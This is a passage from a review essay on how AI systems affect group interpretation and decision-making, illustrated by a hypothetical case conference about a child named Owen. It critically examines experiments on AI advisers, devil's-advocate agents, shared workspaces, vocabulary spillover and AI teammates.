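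All of these participants were laypeople working alone, although Miller had experts in mind. There is some evidence from clinicians. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025), a long-running case study, describes clinicians who used a system evaluatively, examining its predictions one by one and comparing each with their own assessment. In *An auditable conditional-strategy framework for open-ended decision-making in complex lung cancer* (2026), physicians stated the clinical requirements more fully when an AI gave them several possible treatment pathways, with the conditions for starting or leaving each one. But they may have copied the additional requirements from the AI's list, and the study didn't compare these physicians with a meeting of specialists or measure any benefit to patients. It recommends recording which pathways doctors adopt, revise or reject, which would also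 help to detect whether the AI is displacing their interpretation.

### Several AI advisers

Consulting several AIs is another way to get rival readings. In *More Isn't Always Better*, 260 people each judged 50 cases with advice from one, three or five AIs, each of which was right 70% of the time. People with three advisers did better than people with one at predicting incomes (74% correct against 71%) and whether someone would want a second date (median scores of 68% and 64%). Having three advisers made no significant difference to predictions of reoffending, and people with five were not significantly more accurate than people with one on any task.

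People with three advisers also had a weaker sense of having decided for themselves, but only on the income task. They rated it 3.1 on a scale from 0 to 6, compared with 3.9 with one adviser and 4.2 with five. This was the only significant difference in 30 comparisons, and one or two would be expected by chance. It would also be odd for three advisers to weaken that sense more than five.

People's answers are better evidence of pressure. When participants on the income task were right at first and most of the three AIs were wrong, they kept their answer 60% of the time if one AI dissented, but only 21% of the time if all three agreed. The other two tasks showed the same pattern, with 75% against 42% and 65% against 32%. People may also feel less sure of themselves on cases that mislead every AI, which would explain part of the gap. Even so, a group that consults several AIs has good reason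 to ask for their disagreements as well as the majority answer. Five AIs that split three to two didn't significantly improve accuracy, so people can probably use only a limited amount of disagreement.

### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

Everyone in the panel experiment had to record an answer before seeing any advice. This is a form of cognitive forcing, arranging a task so that people have to think when they might otherwise just accept an answer. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos took the idea from earlier psychology and applied it to AI advice in 2021. Le and colleagues describe three of the designs, which showed people the AI's answer only if they asked for it, only after they gave their own, or only after a 30-second wait.

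These designs reduced over-reliance compared with ordinary recommendations and explanations. But people trusted the AI less and, as Kornowicz notes, their overall performance didn't improve. In a 2022 study, giving people the AI's explanation without its answer led to better decisions and more learning. But the same approach produced the 41% under-reliance in the house-price experiment. Le and colleagues suggest that their participants struggled to see which answer the explanation supported.

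People who decide before seeing an AI's advice may still misjudge when to keep their own view. Le and colleagues cite studies in which radiologists reading X-rays were less likely to use an AI's advice if they had already made a judgement, even though the AI was more accurate. In the income task, by contrast, participants who had committed to a right answer gave it up 79% of the time when three AIs all contradicted them.

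If each member of Owen's conference announces a conclusion at the start, the group loses the benefit of sharing facts before preferences. The members could instead write down their readings privately, pool their facts aloud, agree on a provisional reading and only then look at the AI's reading, much as a tumour board can record its own recommendation first. This order combines results from quite different experiments, so it would need its own test. It would at least leave a written record of what each person thought before the AI could influence them.

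### An AI that argues against the group

A devil's advocate argues against the view a group favours, whether or not the advocate believes the argument. People often do this badly because they struggle to argue for something they don't believe. Their colleagues may also come to dislike them for it, which matters less for an AI because it has no friendships in the group to lose.

In 2024, Chun-Wei Chiang and colleagues gave this role to an LLM in groups predicting risks. *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (Han and Martelaro, 2026) reports that the LLM could improve decisions under the right conditions. It led groups to examine information more carefully without derailing the discussion.

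*Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) studied groups in which one member had less power than the others. The researchers formed 24 groups of three "seniors" and one "junior" in South Korea and asked each group to choose an employee to promote and a contractor to hire. They told the seniors to protect the company's stability and the juniors to prove themselves with bold choices. Everyone believed that the seniors would decide afterwards whether the junior deserved a bonus.

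Each group made one decision without AI and one with an AI that posted after every eight messages. In 12 groups, the AI raised objections, usually as questions. In the other 12, the junior could also send the AI private messages, which it reworded and posted as its own. The AI still raised its own objections in these groups, so the seniors couldn't tell which ones came from the junior. The juniors then rated the experience from 1 to 7.

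| Juniors' average ratings | No AI | AI raises its own objections | AI also relays the junior's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt safe to disagree | 4.3 | 4.1 | 3.2 |
| Felt marginalised | 3.5 | 2.9 | 4.4 |
| Satisfied with how the group decided | 3.8 | 4.9 | 2.9 |

The same team had proposed the relay in *Amplifying Minority Voices* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) to make juniors feel safer, but it made them feel less safe. Juniors saw their ideas dismissed by seniors who didn't know whose they were. "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it," one senior said. The relay was also more work for juniors, who had to follow the discussion, decide what to tell the AI and wait for its turn to speak.

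Juniors much preferred the AI that raised its own objections. One said it made them feel less alone in disagreeing. But across all conditions, groups chose what the seniors preferred about 80% of the time. The tasks had no right answer, so the ratings can't show whether any decisions improved. Only 12 juniors tried each version. An AI can make junior members happier with a process in which they still have little influence.

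*Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) appears to report on the same 12 groups in which the AI raised only its own objections, because the juniors' safety scores match. It is therefore not independent support, but it adds that seniors were also more satisfied and that average workload rose only from 3.9 to 4.1 out of 7, which could be chance. One senior found the AI a useful trigger at first but increasingly ignored it, perhaps partly because it objected on a fixed schedule. The facilitator that Córdova and colleagues built objected when a group seemed to be agreeing too quickly, which gives people more reason to listen.

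In a case conference, a relay would also hide who made a point, which may be the reason to take it seriously. Suppose the doctor privately tells the AI about the mother's injections, and it asks the group, "Could the mother be unwell on Mondays?" The others can't ask the AI how ill the drug makes the mother, and they don't know that the doctor could tell them. An AI that says "Nobody has yet explained the Mondays" would give the doctor an opening to speak for herself.

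Han and Martelaro tested an AI that challenges designs with 45 design students, each working alone on a new website for reporting problems such as potholes to a city. After a first draft, 15 students simply reflected on their work. Another 15 followed written prompts about conflicts between the people the site would affect. For the other 15, an AI raised eight objections on behalf of those people in a deliberately adversarial tone. One was that older residents might not use a smartphone.

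Students who received the AI's objections edited an average of 1.9 ideas, compared with 1.6 for those with written prompts and 0.5 for those who only reflected. The first two figures are too close to distinguish. The AI and written-prompt groups also gave the same average rating, 5.5 out of 7, for how much they had reconsidered what makes a design effective, compared with 4.0 in the reflection group. The written prompts therefore achieved much of what the AI did. The AI's objections were more specific, and students who received them reported a bigger change in their thinking than those who only reflected. A drawback of the written prompts was that students who used them added fewer new ideas than those who only reflected.

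Most students enjoyed arguing with the AI, though one felt that it criticised "every aspect I think of". They could also mark parts of the design that they didn't want it to challenge, and 11 of the 15 used this to protect ideas they already had. Designers can reasonably settle some questions before moving on to others. But if the chair of Owen's conference could exempt the leading theory from criticism, the AI would challenge only the alternatives.

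### Who writes the list of readings

The main objection to evaluative AI is that whoever lists the hypotheses has already framed the case. A group that carefully weighs two readings may never think of a third. Under the weight-of-evidence formula, the list can also change what each fact appears to show.

Suppose that children in Owen's situation miss Mondays in 30% of cases of neglect, 20% of cases of violence and 80% of cases in which they are caring for a parent. (These figures are invented.) If the AI lists only neglect and violence, the missed Mondays support neglect:

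$$\log \frac{0.3}{0.2} \approx +0.41$$

If it adds caring and treats all three as equally likely beforehand, the chance of missed Mondays without neglect becomes the average of 20% and 80%. The same fact now counts against neglect:

$$\log \frac{0.3}{0.5} \approx -0.51$$

Nothing about Owen has changed. A conference that saw only the first list would seem to have objective evidence of neglect, and checking the sum wouldn't reveal the problem.

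Choosing which evidence to show also steers people, even when the list of answers is complete. In a second experiment with 844 people, Li and colleagues used an algorithm to select which of GPT-4's analyses each person saw. The algorithm computed a target answer by combining the statistical model's recommendation with a prediction of what the person would have said alone, then showed the analyses most likely to lead the person to that target. On the income task, 64% of the analyses shown supported the model's recommendation when the target matched it, but only 11% did when the target differed. This selection made people more accurate than most other ways of presenting the analyses did, and they over-relied less on the model. Li and colleagues warn that someone could use the same method to push judges towards harsher treatment of a particular group.

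An AI that lists several readings without recommending one still frames the decision. A recommendation is no better, because it presents only one reading. Groups without AI also work within a frame that someone chose, perhaps whoever designed the form or spoke first. It is more useful to compare lists by how easily a group can add to them. In Zheng and colleagues' prototype, the doctor can add a diagnosis, but only from a fixed menu. That is reasonable for moles, which doctors have classified for a long time, but no one has a complete list of what might be happening in a family.

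The experiments on evaluative AI can't show how serious the problem is, because their lists included every possible answer. Every house had a low, medium or high price, and every stranger earned either more or less than the median. A direct test would give some conferences an AI list that omits the best reading, count how many add it, and compare them with conferences given a human chair's list or no list.

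Until someone runs that test, it is safer for the members to write the first list themselves and then ask the AI what they have missed. If the agencies' files don't mention the Sunday injections, the AI may never suggest that Owen is looking after his mother, while the doctor could suggest it immediately. The members could also list separately any facts that none of the readings explains.

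## Shared workspaces that show who thinks what

If the members of Owen's conference write down their own readings, someone still has to put them where everyone can see them. The doctor thinks that Owen caring for his mother explains nearly everything, and the police officer suspects that his father is hurting him. An AI could show these two readings side by side, each with the name of the person who holds it and the facts behind it, and leave the members to compare them. If it instead combined the four sets of notes into one sentence, such as "Owen is probably caring for his mother, with some concern about his father," it would state a view that nobody in the room holds.

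### Why a team needs to know where a reading came from

Professionals seldom check everything a colleague tells them. In *Envisioning Sensemaking in Multi-Human, Multi-Agent Collaborative Knowledge Work*, Guan and Rieh (2026) point out that team members trust each other's judgements because of reputation, expertise and experience of working together. If the doctor says that Owen's bruise looks like the result of a fall, the others accept it because she has seen the bruise. If she pastes in a paragraph from an AI, they can't tell whether she used the AI to test her own assessment or instead of making one. Guan and Rieh fear that teams will either spend time rechecking work they would normally trust, or accept it without the discussion it needs.

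Professionals in software product teams interviewed for *Vibe Coding in Product Teams* (2025) also wanted to know which parts of the work they could trust and which needed review. One stressed the need to "keep track of who signed off on what".

People can't reliably supply this information afterwards. In *The AI Memory Gap*, Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2025) asked 184 people for short ideas on problems such as ocean plastic waste, and then for a sentence about each idea. People did each step alone or with a chatbot. A week later, they reread the sentences and said where the ideas had come from.

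| Source of the idea | Source of the sentence | Correct about the idea's source |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | Person alone | 92% |
| Person alone | With chatbot | 64% |
| With chatbot | With chatbot | 79% |
| With chatbot | Person alone | 38% |

When people had taken an idea from the chatbot and put it in their own words, they usually remembered it as their own. They were nearly as confident in these answers (80 out of 100) as in their answers about ideas and sentences that were entirely theirs (85). A conscientious professional is likely to reword an AI's suggestions in the same way. The experiment may exaggerate the problem, because participants produced 40 ideas in one session on topics in which they had no stake. A doctor might better remember where she got a theory about her own patient. It is still safer for a workspace to record the source of each idea as people work than to rely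 on their memory.

A shared workspace has to show both where each reading came from and who holds it now. *Who Asked for This?* (2026) notes that a label saying only "human" or "AI" can't show how successive rounds of proofreading and rewriting shaped a passage. Even a full history of edits doesn't show who now believes the result. *When No One Owns the Judgment* (2026) points out that provenance, the record of where something came from, can reveal that an AI was involved but not who understands and endorses the judgement.

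### A workspace that keeps rival readings apart

Guan and Rieh propose five principles for these workspaces:

- **Layered representations:** people can set out their understanding at several levels, from raw data to hypotheses, and edit all of them.
- **Gaps in understanding:** the system helps people notice what they don't yet understand and work towards it.
- **Critical engagement:** people evaluate and reorganise the material instead of just accepting finished conclusions.
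- **Verifiability:** each person can explain how she reached her interpretation.
- **Accountability:** everyone's contributions stay visible, comparable and open to revision, so the group can trace how its understanding changed.

Their design uses three kinds of AI agent. Each person has a private workspace with a *partner agent* that looks for gaps in the person's reasoning and suggests alternatives. In their example, a financial analyst thinks shares in one sector fall when companies' borrowing costs rise relative to the government's. Her partner agent points out that she has ignored the times when this didn't happen.

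When she is ready, she submits her hypothesis and evidence to the group. A *shared space agent* compares them with what the group already has and proposes where they belong. Her colleagues can accept, revise or reject the proposal. An *orchestrator agent* records who contributed what and the evidence they gave. If a colleague submits a competing hypothesis, the shared space agent keeps the two as separate candidates until people decide what to do with them.

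The private stage gives people time to develop an idea before others see it. Guan and Rieh cite research in which early, unstructured material was harder for colleagues to build on than later, more coherent work. But a partner agent that rewords vague ideas could make them too clear too soon. Private help may also leave colleagues less informed. In the hiring experiment by Córdova and colleagues, the shared facilitator was better than the private ones at bringing out facts about the right candidate.

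The shared space agent would have considerable influence because it has to judge whether two readings are rivals before it can keep them apart. In Owen's case, the caring and violence readings may both be true. If the agent presents them as competing explanations, the group may waste time arguing over which is right. If it treats the father's visits as a detail of the caring story, the violence reading disappears. Members can reverse the agent's choice only if they notice it, so it would be better for the person who submits a reading to say how it relates to the others. The design is a proposal, and Guan and Rieh report no study of people using it.

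### Showing differences without giving instructions

Group awareness tools show members how their knowledge, opinions or contributions differ, without telling them what to do about it. *Design Guidance Towards Addressing Over-Reliance on AI in Sensemaking* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contrasts them with AI systems that give a group step-by-step instructions, which its members may follow passively. For example, a chart might show students how well each of them claims to know each topic in a project, and the students decide for themselves what the differences mean. The theory is that an unexpected difference creates a conflict in people's minds, which leads them to explain and discuss their views.

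An older experiment suggests that showing who thinks what can help a lone member who is right. In *Supporting Collaborative Learning with Augmented Group Awareness Tools*, Bodemer and Buder (2006) put 64 students into groups of four, which used an anonymous text chat to discuss whether light "goes forever" or "dies out". One student in each group had all the material, which supported the correct answer, "goes forever". The other three had selections that favoured "dies out".

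In half of the groups, students rated each message for how much they agreed with it and how new it was. A graph showed everyone the average ratings, so a message could stand out as new even if most of the group disagreed with it. All students answered the question individually before and after the discussion, and received a score from 0 to 100 that combined correctness with confidence. The average score of students in the majority rose from 38 to 75 with the graph, but only from 30 to 37 without it.

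The difference is large, but there were only eight groups of each kind. The statistical tests also treated the students as independent, although they had talked in groups, so the result is less certain than it looks. Rating the messages may itself have helped by making students read each one more carefully. The tool didn't use AI, and it showed the group what its members disagreed about but not who disagreed.

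AI could extend these displays to things nobody has rated. Zhao and colleagues would use simple rules to count contributions, and AI only for judgments that require understanding what people said, such as whether they are building on each other's ideas or talking past each other. In their mock-up, the members' own ratings remain the main chart, and the AI's assessment appears as background shading. A pale area means the discussion didn't match what people said they knew. Anyone can point to it to see the AI's confidence and the quotations behind its assessment.

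In Owen's conference, all four might say they understand the mother's illness. A pale area could lead them to a quotation in which the teacher calls it "her bad back", and the doctor could then explain what multiple sclerosis does. These design ideas are preliminary, and it is unclear whether a group would treat the shading as a question to discuss or as a grade.

### Whether people or the AI should arrange the material

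A group can also build the display during the meeting. *MeetMap* (Chen, Yap and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool for video meetings that turns speech into short notes, coloured by speaker and labelled as questions, ideas, pros or cons. In one version, people link the notes into a map themselves, while in the other the AI drafts a map that they can edit. Ten pairs tried both versions, as well as an ordinary video call with AI summaries and a shared document, while discussing university issues such as attendance checks.

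Participants rated both versions as more helpful than the ordinary setup for reaching a consensus. They felt more in control when they made the map themselves, and said that making it helped them understand the conversation. They valued the AI's map more for reviewing the meeting afterwards. One participant noticed that the AI had labelled a benefit as a drawback, and asked whether the pair had misunderstood each other. Three participants found it less confrontational to raise a misunderstanding through the AI's notes than directly. Chen and colleagues didn't test whether people actually understood more or made better decisions. They also studied only pairs, so no participant could be outnumbered.

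Huang, Suh and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Scaffolding*, tested a more elaborate workspace with individual analysts rather than groups. The analyst writes a claim, such as "Asia is cheaper but more crowded", and the system draws relevant charts. She can split her account into branches to pursue different explanations. A timeline records how her claims change, and a board lists her questions as open, resolved or stalled.

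Twenty people who regularly used data-visualisation software recommended places to live in one task and places to visit in another. Each person used this system for one task and a more conventional AI tool for the other. With the conventional tool, they explored the data first and wrote afterwards.

| Average per person | Conventional tool | Narrative Scaffolding |
|---|---|---|
| Insights | 6.9 | 15.7 |
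| Alternatives considered | 3.3 | 8.8 |
| Factors used in the decision, out of eight | 2.5 | 3.8 |
| Occasions of reflection | 6.5 | 14.8 |
| Minutes spent | 29.8 | 31.6 |

People with the new system thought about more possibilities in nearly the same time. But only 35% of their reflections led to an edit within 30 seconds, compared with 59% with the conventional tool. That is about five such edits per person instead of four, so most of the additional reflection had no immediate effect on what people wrote. Huang and colleagues point out that reflection can also confirm a conclusion. The tasks had no right answers, so the experiment can't show that the analyses were more accurate.

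Huang and colleagues also acknowledge that the system does more to open up alternatives than to bring them back together. This could be a bigger problem for a group than for an analyst working alone. In Owen's conference, each branch would belong to a colleague, who might be offended if the group abandoned it.

### Goals that change as the group learns

A workspace also needs to let the group change its goal. Comes contrasts sensemaking with optimisation, in which someone sets a goal and a system looks for the best way to reach it. Suppose the teacher enters "improve Owen's attendance" as the goal, and the AI recommends a taxi to school on Mondays. That might well work, but once the group learns that his mother can't get out of bed on those days, it may decide that having someone there to look after her is more important. If AI systems collected the data, chose the taxi and booked it without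 human involvement, nobody could discover that the goal was wrong. Comes calls this extreme case an "optimisation cascade".

Her agenda for "Sensemaking AI" has three parts. Automation should leave people able to reinterpret a situation. People should have collective control over networks of humans and AI systems, because overseeing each component separately doesn't control the combined effects. And AI systems should make their assumptions about values explicit so people can revise them. She suggests that automated systems have a fallback in which they slow down, show where information came from, invite dissent and, if necessary, hand the decision to people. Some values, most obviously Owen's safety, may still be off limits for trade-offs.

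Comes reviewed 101 papers on human-centred AI and found that 66 dealt with AI supporting one person. Only 22 dealt with several people, including 13 about human-AI teams and nine about one AI serving many people. She classified the papers alone and searched only for the term "human-centred AI" or its abbreviation, so she would have missed many studies of groups that use other terms, including research on awareness tools. But *Who Does What?* (2026) also describes group dynamics in decisions with LLMs as underexplored. *Searching for Synergy in Shared Workspace Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) studied teams whose members had different private information, but the members were simulated.

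Guan and Rieh's principles therefore have little support from experiments with human groups. The closest evidence for layered representations is what ten pairs thought of MeetMap. The closest evidence for noticing gaps is Huang and colleagues' experiment, which tested individuals. That experiment is also the closest evidence for critical engagement, along with the students' discussion of light, which involved no AI. None of these studies tested verifiability or accountability in groups, so it is unknown whether a group interprets a case better when it can see who wrote each item and the evidence behind it. No group experiments have tested Comes's three proposals either.

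### One screen for Owen's conference

Halfway through the meeting, a screen that follows these ideas might look like this.

| What the screen shows | Who wrote it, and how | Where it stands |
|---|---|---|
| Goal: find out whether Owen is safe on Sunday nights | The group, replacing the teacher's "improve attendance" | Agreed |
| Reading: Owen stays at home to look after his mother | Doctor, before the meeting, without AI | Teacher agrees; police officer thinks it is incomplete |
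| Reading: his father hurts him, and he stays at home until the marks fade | Police officer, before the meeting, without AI | Doctor doubts it; social worker is undecided |
| Fact: his mother's Sunday injection can leave her weak on Mondays | Doctor, with the mother's permission | Nobody disputes it |
| Quotation: "Not when Dad's here" | Owen's words, as the social worker reported them; AI copied them from the transcript | Unresolved: does he mean now, or before April? |
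| Question: did Owen miss Mondays before the injections began? | AI suggested it; teacher adopted it | Open: teacher will check the register by Thursday |
| Remark: "something about it bothered me" | Social worker; AI copied it from the transcript | Unexplained |

The AI has copied two quotations and suggested a question, but it hasn't ranked the readings or combined them. The members fill in the last column themselves, because an AI that treated silence as agreement could record a consensus that doesn't exist. If the register shows that Owen was already missing Mondays last winter, everyone can see that this counts against the doctor's reading and ask her what she now thinks. They can also see that both readings call for the same next step, having someone talk to Owen alone.

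### What the screen costs

Seven rows are easy to read, but a case with 30 facts and four people's opinions on each would have 120 entries. All 20 participants in the MeetMap study found a full transcript excessive and preferred short notes. The maps didn't increase their reported workload, but the study only covered short conversations between two people. Owen's group could hide the items it has settled, as long as any member can bring one back. If an AI decided what to hide, it would again be selecting the facts.

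Showing who contributed what lets colleagues ask the doctor how ill the drug makes the mother, but it also lets a senior colleague hold an unpopular interpretation against the person who proposed it. The lone students who knew about light persuaded their groups in an anonymous chat. But in the South Korean experiment where an AI relayed junior members' objections without naming them, seniors dismissed the objections and the juniors felt less safe. The results may differ because all the students were anonymous and had equal status, whereas only the juniors' messages were anonymous in the experiment. A group could therefore collect everyone's first interpretation anonymously, show them all at once, and add names when people are ready to defend them, though facts should have names from the start.

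The record can also harm people outside the group. The police officer's suspicion about Owen's father would remain in the file even if the group later rejected it, and a new social worker might mistake it for a finding. The group should at least record when and why it rejected an interpretation.

Keeping disagreements open is most dangerous when there is little time. If the neighbour calls the police on a Sunday night because a child is screaming, nobody should wait for the teacher to check the register. A system that slows down and invites dissent suits a planned conference much better than this call. But the officers can go to the flat and act on the violence reading without the group having to agree that it is true. The doctor's reading is still useful to them, because if they take Owen somewhere safe, someone will have to look after his mother in the morning.

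The group should decide in advance who may act alone in an emergency, and how soon everyone must meet afterwards. Less urgent disagreements need a deadline too, or the workspace could show both interpretations for months while Owen keeps missing school.

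## What an AI team member does to talk between colleagues

Suppose an AI joins the four professionals at Owen's conference through a speaker on the table. It calls Owen's cooking and tiredness his "caring load" and recommends a young carers' service. The professionals turn the recommendation down because they want to talk to Owen first, but ten minutes later the teacher and the doctor are using the phrase "caring load" with each other. This is spillover, an AI's effect on how people talk and think with each other, beyond their exchanges with the AI. Any measure of reliance would miss it here, because the professionals rejected the AI's recommendation.

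Spillover could alter a group's understanding in several ways, even if nobody follows the AI's advice. Shared words carry assumptions with them, as "caring load" implies that Owen is a carer. Attention is limited, so if the AI has just mentioned the Mondays, the group may spend the next 20 minutes on them and hardly discuss the father's visits. The AI might also change members' mental models, for example by talking as if a referral always follows a meeting. And it could affect cohesion, the sense of belonging together. A teacher who feels like an outsider is less likely to correct the police officer.

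### Words that people carry into the next conversation

Riedl, Savage and Zvelebilova looked for these effects in two randomised experiments in *Cognitive Spillover in Human-AI Teams* (2024, revised 2026). In the first, 97 people on a university campus answered five customer complaints with help from ChatGPT (GPT-4o). Hidden instructions made it suggest warm, empathic replies to some participants and formal ones to others. Each participant then spent about five minutes face to face with an interviewer who didn't know which version they had used. The interviewer asked about the work, such as what approach a customer service team should agree on, and not about the AI.

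People who have just answered complaints will say "issue" and "response" whichever version helped them. To allow for this, the researchers counted how many words in each remark had also appeared in that person's own chat. They then counted again using the chat of a random participant from the other group. If $S$ is the set of words in a remark, and $E$ is the set of words in a chat, the average difference was

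$$|S \cap E_{\text{own}}| - |S \cap E_{\text{other}}| = 3.00 - 2.79 = 0.21.$$

Both chats use ordinary task vocabulary, but they differ in words such as "sorry", which 35 people saw in the empathic version and three in the formal one, and "regarding", which three people saw in the empathic version and 32 in the formal one.

The difference was unlikely to be chance (p = 0.0185), and it persisted when the researchers removed remarks that referred to the AI. A second analysis, adjusted for remark length and differences between speakers, estimated the increase at 16%, with a 95% range of roughly 1% to 36%. Riedl and colleagues describe this as about one extra word in a typical 20-word remark, but their averages imply one extra word in every five remarks.

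The effect on speech is small, and the evidence of an effect on thinking is weaker. Before and after using ChatGPT, participants also wrote down what strategies a customer service team should adopt. People who had used the same version didn't give noticeably more similar answers afterwards (p = 0.442), though the answers were short, so the test could have missed a modest change. The teacher in Owen's conference might likewise say "caring load" because the phrase is handy, without having changed her mind.

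### A voice that gives hints to a team

In the second experiment, 69 people in 20 teams of three or four had 40 minutes on a video call to work out the rules that made treasure chests "cursed". A voice that the researchers introduced as an AI assistant gave hints at fixed times. The hints were recordings, so the experiment tested how people react to what they believe is an AI. Half of the teams got useful hints and half got misleading or irrelevant ones. In each half, some teams heard a professional actor's voice and others heard a robotic one.

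The puzzle's parts had no standard names, so a team might say "gems" or "diamonds". The researchers measured how often a team used the assistant's term for an object, and compared objects the assistant had just mentioned ($a$) with objects it hadn't ($b$):

$$\text{effect} = (a_{\text{after}} - a_{\text{before}}) - (b_{\text{after}} - b_{\text{before}})$$

If a team's use of "gems" rose from 40% to 60% after a hint about gems, while its use of the assistant's other terms rose from 50% to 55%, the effect would be 20 minus 5, or 15 percentage points. Across all teams, the effect on the puzzle's main terms was 6 percentage points. Adding the paper's separate estimates gives the effect for each version of the assistant.

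| Assistant | Change in use of its main terms |
|---|---|
| Human voice, useful hints | +15 points |
| Human voice, useless hints | +11 points |
| Robotic voice, useful hints | +6 points |
| Robotic voice, useless hints | −1 point |

Riedl and colleagues conclude that teams resisted a useless assistant's words for the central parts of the puzzle, but these figures suggest that teams did so only when the assistant sounded like a machine. The pattern reversed for two minor terms, with teams adopting a useless assistant's words and moving away from a useful one's. The researchers think people are less guarded about unimportant matters. That doesn't explain why a team would avoid a useful assistant's words, and two terms may be too few to learn much from.

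Teams also talked more about whatever the assistant had just mentioned (p < 0.001). This is unsurprising, since a hint about one curse should lead people to discuss it. But the effect could matter most in a case conference, where time is short and an AI's choice of topic can keep another topic from being discussed.

The evidence on mental models and cohesion is much weaker. Members' ratings of how far they agreed on strategy differed between the four versions, but the reported statistics are inconsistent: the test value implies a p-value of about 0.002, not the 0.041 reported. The test also treats teammates as independent. For cohesion, the researchers counted pronouns, because people who feel part of a group tend to say "we". Teams seemed closest when the useless assistant had a robotic voice, and least close when it had a human one. Riedl and colleagues suggest that people can easily unite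 against a useless machine, but find it harder to exclude one that sounds human. This is plausible, but there were only five teams of each kind, so one or two talkative teams could have produced the pattern.

Most participants didn't trust the assistant, and 77% didn't consider it part of the team. Riedl and colleagues infer that its influence doesn't depend on trust. The experiment does show that people can pick up words from an AI they distrust, so a chair can't learn whether members have adopted its vocabulary by asking whether they trust it. But trust may still strengthen the effect, since words spread most when the assistant was useful and sounded human. *Emerging Scholars' Showcase* describes research in which teams were more cohesive when people saw the AI as a teammate rather than a tool, and this effect depended on their trust in it.

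Neither experiment included people who worked without an assistant, so neither shows whether teams would be better off without one. Riedl and colleagues accept that printed instructions would probably spread words in the same way. But a chair can read an instruction sheet before the meeting and change "caring load" to a more neutral phrase, whereas an AI produces new wording every time it speaks.

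### When the AI does most of the talking

An AI could also make colleagues respond less to each other. In *The Social Cost of an AI Teammate*, a July 2026 experiment, Nia Nixon and colleagues at the University of California, Irvine, asked students whether to send rescuers after a climber stranded near a summit with a storm approaching. Teams had about 18 minutes in a text chat, and midway they learned that the climber had ignored weather warnings. Seventeen teams had three students, and the other 16 had two students and an AI with the persona of a fellow student called "Clever Lamarr".

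The researchers measured how much each person picked up on what teammates had said, using software that compares the content of messages. SmarterArticles' *The Loudest Voice in the Room* (2026) gives the main figures.

| Average for students | All-human teams | Teams with an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Picking up on teammates' contributions | 0.098 | 0.065 |
| Having their own contributions picked up | 0.099 | 0.068 |
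| Sense of belonging | 5.27 | 4.58 |

The AI contributed more than either student in all 16 of its teams, but its messages contained less new information and less substance than theirs. Its contributions were picked up about as much as the students' were. However, the students' scores for responding and being responded to were about a third lower than in all-human teams, and they felt less strongly that everyone had an equal voice. The difference in belonging between the two kinds of team was on the edge of statistical significance.

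In Owen's conference, this kind of response lets one person's fact change another person's interpretation. When the police officer says "He moved out in April," the social worker needs to notice that this conflicts with what Owen told her. If the AI replies first with a tidy paragraph about family separation, she may never respond to what the officer said.

Group size may explain some of the gap, because the students with an AI had one human teammate and the others had two. But each student with an AI also contributed less, although one might expect people in a smaller group to say more. That counts against the group-size explanation, unless the researchers measured each student's share of the conversation, which would fall if the AI talked a lot, even if the students said just as much. A fairer comparison would add the AI to a team of three people.

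Graffius (2026), in *A Critical Analysis of "The Social Cost of an AI Teammate"*, objects that the experiment tested a single persona on a small model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, with strangers who had not agreed on roles or rules. He thinks a quieter AI would plausibly avoid the problem but accepts that nobody has shown this. Students did feel less valued in teams where the AI took up more of the conversation (a correlation of −0.52). But if each of the 16 teams counts once, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about −0.81 to −0.03. Nobody varied how much the AI wrote, so it is unclear whether this made students feel less valued.

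The gap between the two kinds of team didn't change noticeably during the session. Nixon and her colleagues take this to mean that the negative effect is immediate, but with 33 teams, they could easily have missed a gradual change.

*Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task Affects Team Performance* (2025) reports an experiment in which teams with an AI pilot spoke less often and more briefly than all-human teams. As the task got harder, the all-human teams talked slightly more, while the teams with an AI talked less. This is worrying because hard cases most need discussion.

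In ordinary office work, people may ask an AI instead of starting a conversation with a colleague. *AI can weaken relationships between people* (Werdmuller, 2026) describes a *Harvard Business Review* article about a survey of more than a thousand desk workers. Trust and coordination were at least 20% lower where workers turned to AI instead of a teammate. The survey can't show which came first, since people who distrust their colleagues have a good reason to ask an AI instead.

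### Supportive and challenging teammates

The AI's role may matter as much as its presence. *Out of sync* (Nixon, Choi and colleagues, 2026) followed 17 student teams through five weekly sessions of about ten minutes each. Nine teams had an AI that challenged quick agreement, for instance by asking about people the group hadn't considered. Eight had a supportive AI that invited quiet members to speak and pointed out contributions that others had overlooked, but offered no solutions. The software limited each AI to roughly 30% of the messages, so neither could dominate the conversation as Clever Lamarr had.

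Students found the supportive AI less helpful in every session, and some called it an "annoying cheerleader" or a "yes-man". They also rated whether their team combined and built on each other's ideas and dealt with disagreements. On this measure, teams with the supportive AI began below the others but ended above them (p = 0.015), a change that a single-session study would have missed.

The students may have gradually learned from the AI to include each other. Equally, they may have bonded over their annoyance with it, as the puzzle teams seemed to unite against the useless robotic voice. The less helpful a team found the AI, the more it improved (a correlation of 0.64), which fits the second explanation. But 17 teams are too few to separate this pattern from the effect of the AI's role.

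A revision to the AIs may also explain part of the rise among the supportive AI's teams. The researchers revised both AIs after the first session because of feedback that the AIs contributed too little. Nixon and colleagues argue that this can't bias the comparison, since they changed both at the same time. But the revision could have improved the supportive AI more, because its instructions had kept it from saying anything about the task. No team worked without an AI, and the ratings measure how students felt about their teamwork, which can differ from how they worked.

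Students rated the AI as more helpful in weeks when it wrote more. Their trust in AI before the course didn't predict how helpful they found either version. An organisation that chooses its AI teammate by asking staff which one is more helpful may therefore end up with the one that talks most. In the rescue experiment, that kind of AI was also associated with students feeling less valued.

### More balanced proposals at Procter & Gamble

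Unlike these experiments, *The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell’Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an AI teammate improves professional work. It studied 791 professionals at the consumer-goods company Procter & Gamble. In mid-2024, each person spent a day on a real problem from their own business unit, such as developing an idea for a new product or its packaging. Some worked alone, and others worked in pairs of one research and development (R&D) specialist and one commercial specialist. About half of the individuals and half of the pairs had a tool built on GPT-4. Expert evaluators then scored the proposals without knowing who had produced them or how.

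| | Quality compared with individuals without AI, in standard deviations | Proposals in the top tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals without AI | 0 | 5.8% |
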